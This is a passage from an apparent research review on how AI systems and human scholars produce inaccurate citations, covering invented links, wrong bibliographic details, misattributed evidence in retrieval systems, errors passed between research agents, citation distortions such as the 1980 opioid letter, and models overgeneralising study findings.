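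In the strictest version of this design, the model writes only the number of a retrieved document, and ordinary software replaces the number with the stored reference. The model can still choose the wrong document, but it can't cite an invented one as long as everything on the list is real, because the software can reject any number that isn't on the list. However, even large indexes list some papers that don't exist. *GhostCite* found one that exists only as an entry in Google Scholar's citation records.

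The guarantee also disappears if the model itself writes out the reference. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a database is not enough, because the model may corrupt or invent details while processing the search results.

Switching on a search option does not guarantee grounded references. When *GhostCite* repeated its test with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, the average share of invented references went from 52.7% to 54.8%. GPT-5's share rose from 42.5% to 59.0%, while most models' shares barely changed. *GhostCite* reached the models through an intermediary service, so the settings may not have activated the search tools that developers build into their own products, and the result is weak evidence about those products.

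*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found a much lower fabrication rate in a consumer product. When asked about guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons, the default version of the chatbot invented 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%), and fewer than half of its references were entirely correct. The study did not test the chatbot with search switched off, so it cannot show how much of the improvement over older chatbots came from retrieval.

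### Invented links and dead links

The open web has no fixed list of pages to check against, so a broken link may be one the model invented or one to a page that has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, published in April 2026, separates invented links from dead ones using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

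The researchers collected links from ten commercial systems' answers to 100 research questions, and a program tried to open each one. The program looked up each failed link in the archive. The researchers classed the link as dead if the archive had ever saved the page and as invented if it had not. They did not count pages that blocked the program, because nearly all of these opened in a normal browser.

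| System | Links | Did not open | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

About two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's agent had once worked, which suggests that the agent found them through a partly outdated search index. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models together produced roughly 110 broken links, and the archive had no record of any of them. The researchers think these models may have written the addresses without taking them from search results, but could not see inside the systems to check.

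The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. Gemini's agent accounts for most of this difference because it supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and had by far the highest rate of invention. It gave about 113 links per question, of which roughly 15 were invented. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, of which one or two were invented. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may be limited to addresses it has visited, while Gemini's may blend patterns from several pages into a new address.

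The archive test counts a real page as invented if it vanished before the archive saved it, and counts an invented address as valid if it happens to open a live page. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive would make the rates too high. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a better guide to how links fail than to how current products perform.

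Broken links are fairly easy to repair. The researchers gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which runs the same checks, and let them replace links that failed. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors, but 89% of the 600 checked in a real browser led to existing pages. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

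### Real papers with wrong details

Many bibliographic errors also remain when models can search the web. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash could write correct references for 931 real papers, given their titles and authors. The references had to be in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic records. All three models had web search and used it for 97.4% of the requests. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field.

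Most of the wrong fields were missing. Only 1.8% of all fields contained invented details, and 14 of the 2,793 references clearly described a different paper. Because the researchers named a real paper in every request, the test measures how well models reproduce its details, not how often they invent papers.

| Papers | Fields correct | References correct in every field, by model |
|---|---|---|
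| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

A paper's fame should have mattered much less if the models had copied everything from search results. The researchers conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for highly cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones. Part of the gap may exist because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers. For recent papers, Gemini got 83.4% of fields right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude.

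The overall figure also rests on a lenient test of authorship, because the researchers checked only the first author's surname. When they required every surname to match, the share of correct author fields fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. Some of the additional failures were shortened author lists or differences in accent marks, not false names.

To repair the references, the researchers built clibib, a tool that looks up a paper's identifier and returns the record from bibliographic databases without using a language model. They first let GPT-5 and Claude call the tool while searching. This raised the models' share of correct fields from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. In the second method, a program fetched the record after the model had finished, and the model then revised its reference against it. Across all three models, this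 raised correct fields to 91.5% and fully correct references to 78.3%, and introduced errors into only 0.8% of previously correct fields.

The test probably overstates how well the second arrangement works. The program looked up each paper using the address or identifier in the researchers' dataset, whereas in the first arrangement GPT-5 and Claude had to find the right identifier themselves. The researchers had also used clibib to compile many of the correct answers, so its records were likely to agree with them. Even with these advantages, the repair worked mainly on small errors. It fully corrected 57.9% of the references with one or two wrong fields, but only 2 of the 14 that described a different paper.

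## How a grounded answer comes to cite the wrong source

A system that can cite only documents on a fixed list can still choose the wrong one. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), language models wrote explanations of structured records, and every claim had to cite a record that existed and was of the right type. Across 150 test cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited a nonexistent record once and the wrong type of record 985 times. One round of repairs reduced the wrong-type errors to 841, and a second round made no further difference. The designers decided which type of record each claim needed, so a claim that broke their rules may still have been supported.

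Suppose a user asks a grounded system whether evening walks help older people sleep. The system can search a collection that includes the imaginary trial by Okafor and Lindqvist, in which walkers fell asleep nine minutes sooner. It can lose the connection between the trial and this result at any stage from the search to the final draft.

### Search and splitting

A document can match a query closely without containing the answer. A survey of sleep in old age would match much of the query, so it might appear in the results when the trial did not. If the survey lacked the answer, the model could report that it found none, but it might instead supply the answer from memory and cite the survey.

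Models can also mistake a mention of a topic for a discussion of it. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools 102 articles containing the term "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Only 18 of the articles discussed it in any depth. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM recognised all 18, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the other 84 as discussing it in depth. The test did not measure citation, but a tool that makes this mistake could easily cite an article that only names the topic.

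Many systems split documents into short passages and search those. In the walking trial, one passage might describe the participants and another might report that "the intervention group fell asleep nine minutes sooner" without identifying the participants or the intervention. A search for "evening walks" could miss the second passage, and a model that did receive it could attribute the nine minutes to another treatment. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the size of the passages, the model that represents their meaning as numbers and the filters applied to document details all affect which evidence reaches the model that writes the answer.

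Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured this loss of context in two deep research agents that copy excerpts from web pages. They counted an excerpt as faulty if the full page did not support it as it stood. One system had 3.8% faulty excerpts and the other 6.4%, so copying from a single page was one of the most reliable steps in both.

### Evidence about something else

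A system can take a fact about one thing from a document and report it as a fact about something similar. For example, it might find a trial of morning walks and report its result for evening walks. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tested search agents by giving them accurate evidence for a question that resembled the user's but had a different answer. This evidence made the agents less accurate, and they sometimes gave the answer to the similar question. Prompting them to check the exact conditions in the user's question made this error less common but did not eliminate it. The researchers added the evidence to simulated search results themselves, so the experiment shows how agents handle such evidence but not how often they encounter it.

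In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied answers that present clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. Every claim in such an answer comes from a real document, so the answer can pass checks for invented sources and unsupported facts. Their benchmark varied several conditions in combination to separate their effects. Under the most adversarial conditions, the 13 models made this error at rates from 8% to 87%. Models with extra training on medical text reached 86.7%, and Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse.

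After the drug-specific clinical evidence was removed from the retrieved documents, the models stopped crediting one drug with another's results, but every remaining failure was an invented claim. The models could therefore make either error in the same situation, depending on whether the documents contained a result they could misattribute.

In a deployed system, Caruzzo and colleagues found the error in 7.8% of 740 drug–disease pairs, far below the worst rates in the benchmark. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, possibly because fewer documents cover them, so a search is more likely to return pages about older, similar drugs.

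Automated checks miss this error when they test whether a document contains the fact but not whether the fact concerns the right drug. The "According to *P*" test should catch it, because an evaluator must first make clear which drug the sentence is about. Caruzzo and colleagues built a check that compares the drug in the question with the drug in the evidence. The check caught 98.7% of these errors, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were real errors.

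### Citing after the fact

A model can also write a claim from memory and find a citation for it later. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, describe three common ways to produce a cited answer:

- The model answers from memory, and the system then searches for supporting documents.
- The model reads retrieved documents and answers without citations, and the system then runs a separate search for sources to cite.
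- The model reads retrieved documents and writes the citations as part of its answer.

Citations from a separate search cannot show where the model got its claims. When the model writes the citations itself, they may identify the sources it used, but this is not guaranteed.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally influenced the claim. A citation can therefore be correct without being faithful. If a model states from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a page that confirms it, a reader will find the support even though the model did not use the page.

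The model might instead misattribute the answer to a page about Berlin's nightlife because the page contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues call both cases *post-rationalisation*. Whether post-rationalisation produces an unsupported citation depends on what else the matching page contains.

The researchers looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write cited answers from retrieved documents. The model answered 1,444 questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia, and never cited a document outside those five. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, pasted it at the end of a different document and asked the question again.

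One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the answer, "Carl Weathers", to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited the Nixon passage along with two others. The table covers only the new answers that repeated the original phrase, because the researchers could not compare citations when the phrase had changed.

| Document that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Answers that cited the altered document |
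|---|---|---|
| Random document | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The experiment assumes that the altered documents did not contain the claim. To test this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited an altered document and asked the question again with only that document. The model repeated the original statement in 14–21% of cases, compared with roughly 30–40% when it was given only the sources it had originally cited. The difference suggests that most of the altered documents lacked the claim, but the low rate with the original sources makes this a noisy test.

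The experiment by Wallat and colleagues is stronger evidence that a matching phrase can attract a citation, especially in a document on the right subject, than that the model answered from memory. The model may instead have read Weathers's name in a genuine source and then cited every document that contained it. Their summary figure, "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", comes from documents they had altered to attract a citation, so it is not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. They tested only one model.

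Al Kalbani and colleagues found a stranger case when they asked NotebookLM to review the Spanish plume articles using only those articles. NotebookLM attributed a quotation to a 2024 article and gave a page number the article does not have. The quoted sentence was not in the article, but it appeared word for word in a referee's comment on the manuscript. The model may have memorised the comment in training and cited the article it concerned.

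Checking whether sources support a model's claims cannot show whether the model used those sources. In *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, Gonehal, Wen and Novey point out that two medical models could each have 87% of their claims supported even if one uses the evidence and the other produces plausible content from its training. They propose measuring how much of a model's hallucination disappears when it receives the evidence. If hallucinations fell from 40% of claims to 10%, for example, the evidence would have removed three-quarters of them. This measures a model's overall reliance on evidence but does not show which document influenced a particular sentence.

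### What triggers a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to find out what makes a model cite. They asked it each short factual question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

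For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the supporting document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." After writing "Kampala", the model could continue with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop. The researchers subtracted the model's score for the full stop from its score for the bracket. The higher this difference, *D*, the more likely the model was to start a citation rather than end the sentence.

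They then copied selected internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the effect:

Score = (*D* after patching − *D* with unrelated document) / (*D* with supporting document − *D* with unrelated document)

A score of 0 means the copied values made no difference, and a score of 1 means they fully restored the preference for citing. If *D* was 4 with the supporting document and −2 with the unrelated one, a patch that raised *D* from −2 to 1 would score 3/6, or 0.5.

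The question was identical in both runs, but copying the internal values for "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. These values seemed to record that the same name had appeared in the document. Many other components also contributed. Disrupting certain components one at a time removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10–30%.

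Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal values for the answer were not among the strongest influences on whether it cited a document. Those values should matter a great deal if the model cites a document because it took the answer from it. The researchers suggest that whether the model cites a document depends largely on shallow cues such as matching names.

They also changed the strength of the components they had identified. Strengthening by 20% the components that favoured citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on the answers. Weakening components that citing depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. This is the study's best evidence that citing and answering are partly separate processes, because the citations changed while the answers stayed mostly intact.

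On harder questions with several documents, amplifying the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. It also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so the components affect more than citation.

Al Kalbani and colleagues say that van Dort and Heuss found the decision to cite "is separable" from whether the passage is the source of the statement. Van Dort and Heuss also write at one point that a separate process can generate the citation. But they acknowledge in their conclusion that they did not map how the model produces its answer, so they could not test how far the two processes overlap.

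The researchers drew the unrelated sentences at random, which also limits the result. Most would have named a different country or person, so the model could have distinguished the two kinds of document by matching names alone. It might have behaved differently with a document about Uganda that did not mention the country's capital.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) attributes unsupported citations to poor coordination between the model's attention, which brings in information from the supplied text, and its feed-forward networks, which add what the model learned in training. The paper disputes the view that these citations come simply from relying too much on memory. In this account, how the coordination fails depends on the model's size.

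A document's stated author can also affect whether a model cites it. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) told three models who had written the source documents and compared their citations under different authorship labels. Adding this information changed the quality of the models' attributions by 3–18%. The models could also favour documents labelled as written by people over those labelled as written by AI. Favouring one document leads to an unsupported citation if that document lacks the cited fact, but not necessarily if both documents contain it.

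### Several sources under one citation

An answer often combines facts from several documents. A model might write one sentence that includes the nine-minute figure from Okafor and Lindqvist's trial and a finding about memory from another study, but cites only the trial. Both facts have sources, but a reader who follows the citation will find only the first.

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, use "citation failure" for cases where the answer is helpful but the model does not cite all the evidence for it, and "response failure" for cases where the answer is flawed and no complete evidence exists. The sentence about walking is a citation failure because adding the study of memory would fix it, whereas an invented result is a response failure that no extra reference could fix.

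Hirsch and colleagues' results suggest that summarising documents together is riskier than summarising them separately. In Nvidia's open-source research agent AI-Q, the component that summarises all the documents returned by a search made mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences. In two other systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the components that summarise one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences. The systems ran on different language models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference. The model matters too, because MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit had very different error rates on the same task.

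### Handovers between agents

In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, searcher agents collect and condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that prepares an outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts chapters. Each agent may work from another agent's summary without seeing the original page, and both the facts and their citations can change along the way.

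To find where errors begin, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with the material that the agent had received. They sorted mistakes in written text into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the input does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the sentence depends on input that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had citations, but the agent left them all out.
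- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some citations but left out others that the sentence needed.

A "mistake" in this study can therefore be a missing citation or an unsupported one. The researchers gave the systems 20 research questions and sampled up to ten outputs per question from each type of agent.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying excerpts from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
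| Summarising search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Planning the report | 22.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

GPT-5 mini made these judgments. Its verdicts matched the human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences checked from AI-Q (kappa = 0.62), so small differences in the table may mean little.

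Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in the final reports back through the agents. They attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher agents, although the researcher agents made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that not everything the researcher agents write reaches the final report. Another is that the tracing method starts with the last agent and stops when it finds a mistake, so if both a researcher agent and the orchestrator mishandled a sentence, the error is attributed to the orchestrator.

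In MS-Agent, the orchestrator and the reporter caused roughly equal shares of the errors. Nearly all the orchestrator's errors involved citations. Some final reports cited the IDs of the reporter's internal notes instead of the original sources, so readers could not follow those citations to a source.

Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit's final reports, compared with about 31% for AI-Q and 11% for MS-Agent. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that did not contain them. TrajectoryKit used a small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every agent, while the other two systems used stronger models as orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's capability affects the type of error more than the division of labour does, but they did not test the same system with different models.

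Later agents can also pass on an earlier agent's error. In one case, a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator both reported it faithfully. In another, the orchestrator reworded a researcher's invented claim in more general terms and kept its citations. An agent that checks its work only against its own input would miss such errors, because the input is already wrong.

The researchers tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the cited pages instead of the notes written by AI-Q's researcher agents. The other told it not to use uncited information. The table shows recall, the share of claims that the cited sources support, and precision, the share of citations that are relevant to their claims.

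| Version of AI-Q | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With excerpts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| With the instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change noticeably affected the reports' overall quality. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so chance could account for some of the improvement. With the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%. The other 23.0% came from the researcher agents' notes.

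## How a claim drifts from what its source says

Scholars often learn of a finding from a later paper's account of it, much as AI agents work from one another's notes. The account can change with each retelling, until a sentence cites the original paper for a claim that paper does not support.

### How a weak claim gained authority

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim through the literature. The claim, which many researchers believed, was that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid, and that this protein, known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscle.

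Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found 242 papers that discussed whether β amyloid or closely related molecules are abnormally present in these patients' muscles. He extracted every statement on the question, along with the papers cited for it, and built a network of 675 citations. He labelled each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and recorded which papers contained relevant experiments. A second researcher checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

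Four papers with original data supported the claim. All came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to all ten.

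Some researchers cited data that weakened the claim but misstated what the data showed, which Greenberg calls "citation diversion". One laboratory had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim.

Other researchers presented a hypothesis as fact. One paper had suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it to support the statement that the deposits come before other damage. Twenty-seven papers made some version of this claim about timing. Nine of their 37 citations for it were misattributions, because the cited papers did not discuss timing.

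Repetition made the claim look better supported than it was. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Paths multiply faster than citations. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, there are 14 citations but 40 paths from the ten papers to the experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Over the same period, supportive paths increased 777-fold to 220,553. About 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data on the claim.

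Greenberg then ranked the papers with an algorithm like those that search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The ten highest-ranked papers all endorsed the claim. He also simulated a network without selective citation, in which every supportive statement acknowledged the critical papers available at the time. In that network, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too.

The US National Institutes of Health also gave Greenberg copies of nine funded grant applications that discussed the claim. Eight of them cited selectively or presented unsupported statements as fact.

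Greenberg studied how belief in the claim spread and did not test the claim experimentally. A single case cannot show how common the pattern is, but researchers have found it elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes similar mutual citation among supporters of an operation for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* analyzes networks of 764 and 2,926 documents for two claims about irrigation, one about food and the other about water.

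### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, according to the text reprinted in *The Risk of Opioid Addiction*. Because they studied hospital patients, the letter gave no information about people who take opioids at home for months or years.

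Leung and colleagues found that other publications had cited the letter 608 times by March 2017. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that 72% of the citations used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital, so at least 53% did both. According to CBS News, one of the papers said that patients in pain with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

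*The opioid epidemic*, a review of how opioids act on the body, alters Porter and Jick's finding while describing their letter's influence. It states that the four patients had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", but the letter reported no follow-up after discharge.

Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors, but a citation count cannot separate the citations' effect from that of marketing. Drug companies also used research to sell opioids. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* found 3,666 documents that mentioned at least one of 15 scientific articles to support five inaccurate claims, including that opioids are rarely addictive.

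A related idea, "pseudoaddiction", spread without being tested. It is the theory that patients who seek opioids may seem addicted when their pain is undertreated. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed it. Only 18 added to or questioned the theory, using anecdotes or theoretical arguments, and none tested it empirically.

### How faithfully papers usually pass on findings

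In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) used about 13 million pairs of sentences to measure how well scholars report findings in general, which notorious cases cannot show. Their program selected sentences that reported a finding and cited a single source, then compared each with the results and conclusions of the cited paper. A model scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Because authors rarely say which sentence of a source they mean, the researchers kept the score of the best match.

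Most scores were close to 3.5. An accurate but loose summary can also score below 5, so this does not mean that most citations were wrong. Chen and colleagues caution that their score does not measure miscitation directly.

The comparisons between groups are more informative. Scores were higher when authors cited their own work, recent papers, papers in their own field or papers that anyone could read for free. They were lower when the first author was more senior.

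Chen and colleagues also looked for a "telephone effect", in which a claim changes as it passes from paper to paper. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from the same original paper, but one also cited an intermediary paper that had cited the original. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average. They also tended to be less faithful to the original when the intermediary was less faithful to it.

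The average loss is small, since 0.06 is 1.5% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Researchers also chose whether to cite an intermediary, and those who did may have written differently in other ways. Some claims may be hard to restate, which would lower the scores of both the intermediary and the later paper.

### How models broaden findings

A grounded model that has found the right paper must still report it accurately. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested this by having ten models summarise 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They compared 4,900 summaries with the originals.

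They classed a text as "generalised" if its conclusions had at least one of three features:

- **A generic statement:** "parental warmth is protective", with no indication of how many people this applies to.
- **The present tense:** a result that held for the people studied becomes one that holds now.
- **A recommendation:** "patients benefited" becomes "doctors should recommend".

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already contained such a conclusion. The table shows the share of their summaries that did, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

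| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it raised the odds by a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies might prompt them, much as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it. Lowering the models' temperature from 0.7 to 0, the least random setting, reduced the odds by 76%.

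The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than this odds ratio. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would have. The comparison left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts were closest to the originals.

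Many of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted were mild. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT switched to the present tense, writing that it "does not significantly increase" them. Raters of medical citations might well have accepted that, so Peters and Chin-Yee's percentages are not comparable with the 17% of quotations that are wrong in medical journals.

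### Tests of newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to generalise more, but ChatGPT-4.5 did so less than GPT-4 Turbo. Later findings are also mixed. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 often recognised weak evidence but frequently overstated conclusions. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in muscular dystrophy, it acknowledged that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

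In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, models extracted information from papers on microbes that may cause cancer. They rarely added wrong information. These errors came mainly from smaller models, and most were misreadings of the text rather than inventions. The models left things out more often, but usually because they emphasised different details from the experts.

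Other studies have rated models' summaries about as highly as people's. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* found this for a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation, and *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* found similar numbers of errors in a small exploratory comparison. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, experts gave GPT-5's Deep Research summaries an average score of 8.06 and human summaries 7.97. But the experts barely agreed with one another (0.06 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), so these scores are poor evidence that the summaries were equally good. High overall ratings also don't show whether a model still broadens conclusions.

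Models may broaden findings partly because they respond too little to the limits of a study. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models read reports that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, then showed a similar bias in their own choices. The bias was about as strong when the report covered fewer than 50 people as when it covered more than 10,000. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret generic statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Models rated such statements more highly than laypeople or scientists did, and may therefore be less likely to qualify them.

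### Losing one qualification at a time

Suppose Okafor and Lindqvist, who ran the imaginary trial of evening walks, summarise their result cautiously. Three later writers repeat it, each working from the previous version but citing the original trial.

| Writer | Sentence | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor and Lindqvist | Evening walks may help people over 65 fall asleep sooner than keeping to their usual routine. | – |
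| Author of a later study | Evening walks may help people fall asleep sooner than keeping to their usual routine. | Population |
| Author of a review | Evening walks help people fall asleep sooner than keeping to their usual routine. | Hedge |
| Grounded model | Evening walks are an effective sleep treatment. | Comparison group |

The first change extends the result to young adults, whom the trial did not include. The second turns a tentative result from one trial into an established fact. The third hides that the trial compared walking only with doing nothing new, so readers can't tell that another treatment might work much better. A checker who compared the model's sentence with the review would find only one of these changes, and would need to open the trial to find all three.

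A model can also drop several qualifications at once. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The researchers concluded that two specific doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. Llama 3.3's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It kept the population but left out the doses, the duration and the placebo, and added a claim about safety.

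How much a summary can leave out depends on what the reader needs it for. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) expresses the value of a summary as *V* = *R* × *U* / *C*, where *R* is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, *U* is whether the reader can act on the summary, and *C* is the attention that reading it takes. Shortening a summary lowers *C*, but below a certain length it loses the conditions under which the finding holds, and *U* drops sharply. "Evening walks are an effective sleep treatment" may be enough for someone deciding whether to read the trial, but not for someone writing a medical guideline.

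Spitale and Germani's formula illustrates their argument and does not come from data. They worry most about summaries written for one purpose and reused for another, but call this a prediction because nobody has yet followed a machine-written summary from its first use to its last. They also acknowledge that many readers would otherwise read nothing, so even an overstated summary may be better than none.

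### Accurate sentences that mislead

An answer can also mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, argue that grounded systems answer patients' questions too literally. A patient who asks about the symptoms of a condition probably assumes the condition exists, and a doctor would mention any serious doubt about that. A system that only lists the symptoms can leave the patient with a different impression than the original sources would.

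Wong and colleagues sent Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, an AI search engine, 178 queries about 13 disputed diagnoses and 28 medical procedures. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its judgments.

| Query | What the answer mentioned | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a disputed condition | The dispute | 100% | 100% |
| Symptoms of that condition | The dispute | 56% | 69% |
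| Complications of a procedure | Any figures on how common they are | 4% | 5% |
| Complications of a procedure | Benefits of the procedure | 6% | 10% |

The strongest evidence for Wong and colleagues' argument comes from their results on disputed conditions. The same systems mentioned the dispute or left it out depending on how the user phrased the query, although the sources discussed it. The results on complications are harder to interpret because the researchers did not count how many of the cited pages gave figures, so a figure missing from an answer may also have been missing from the source.

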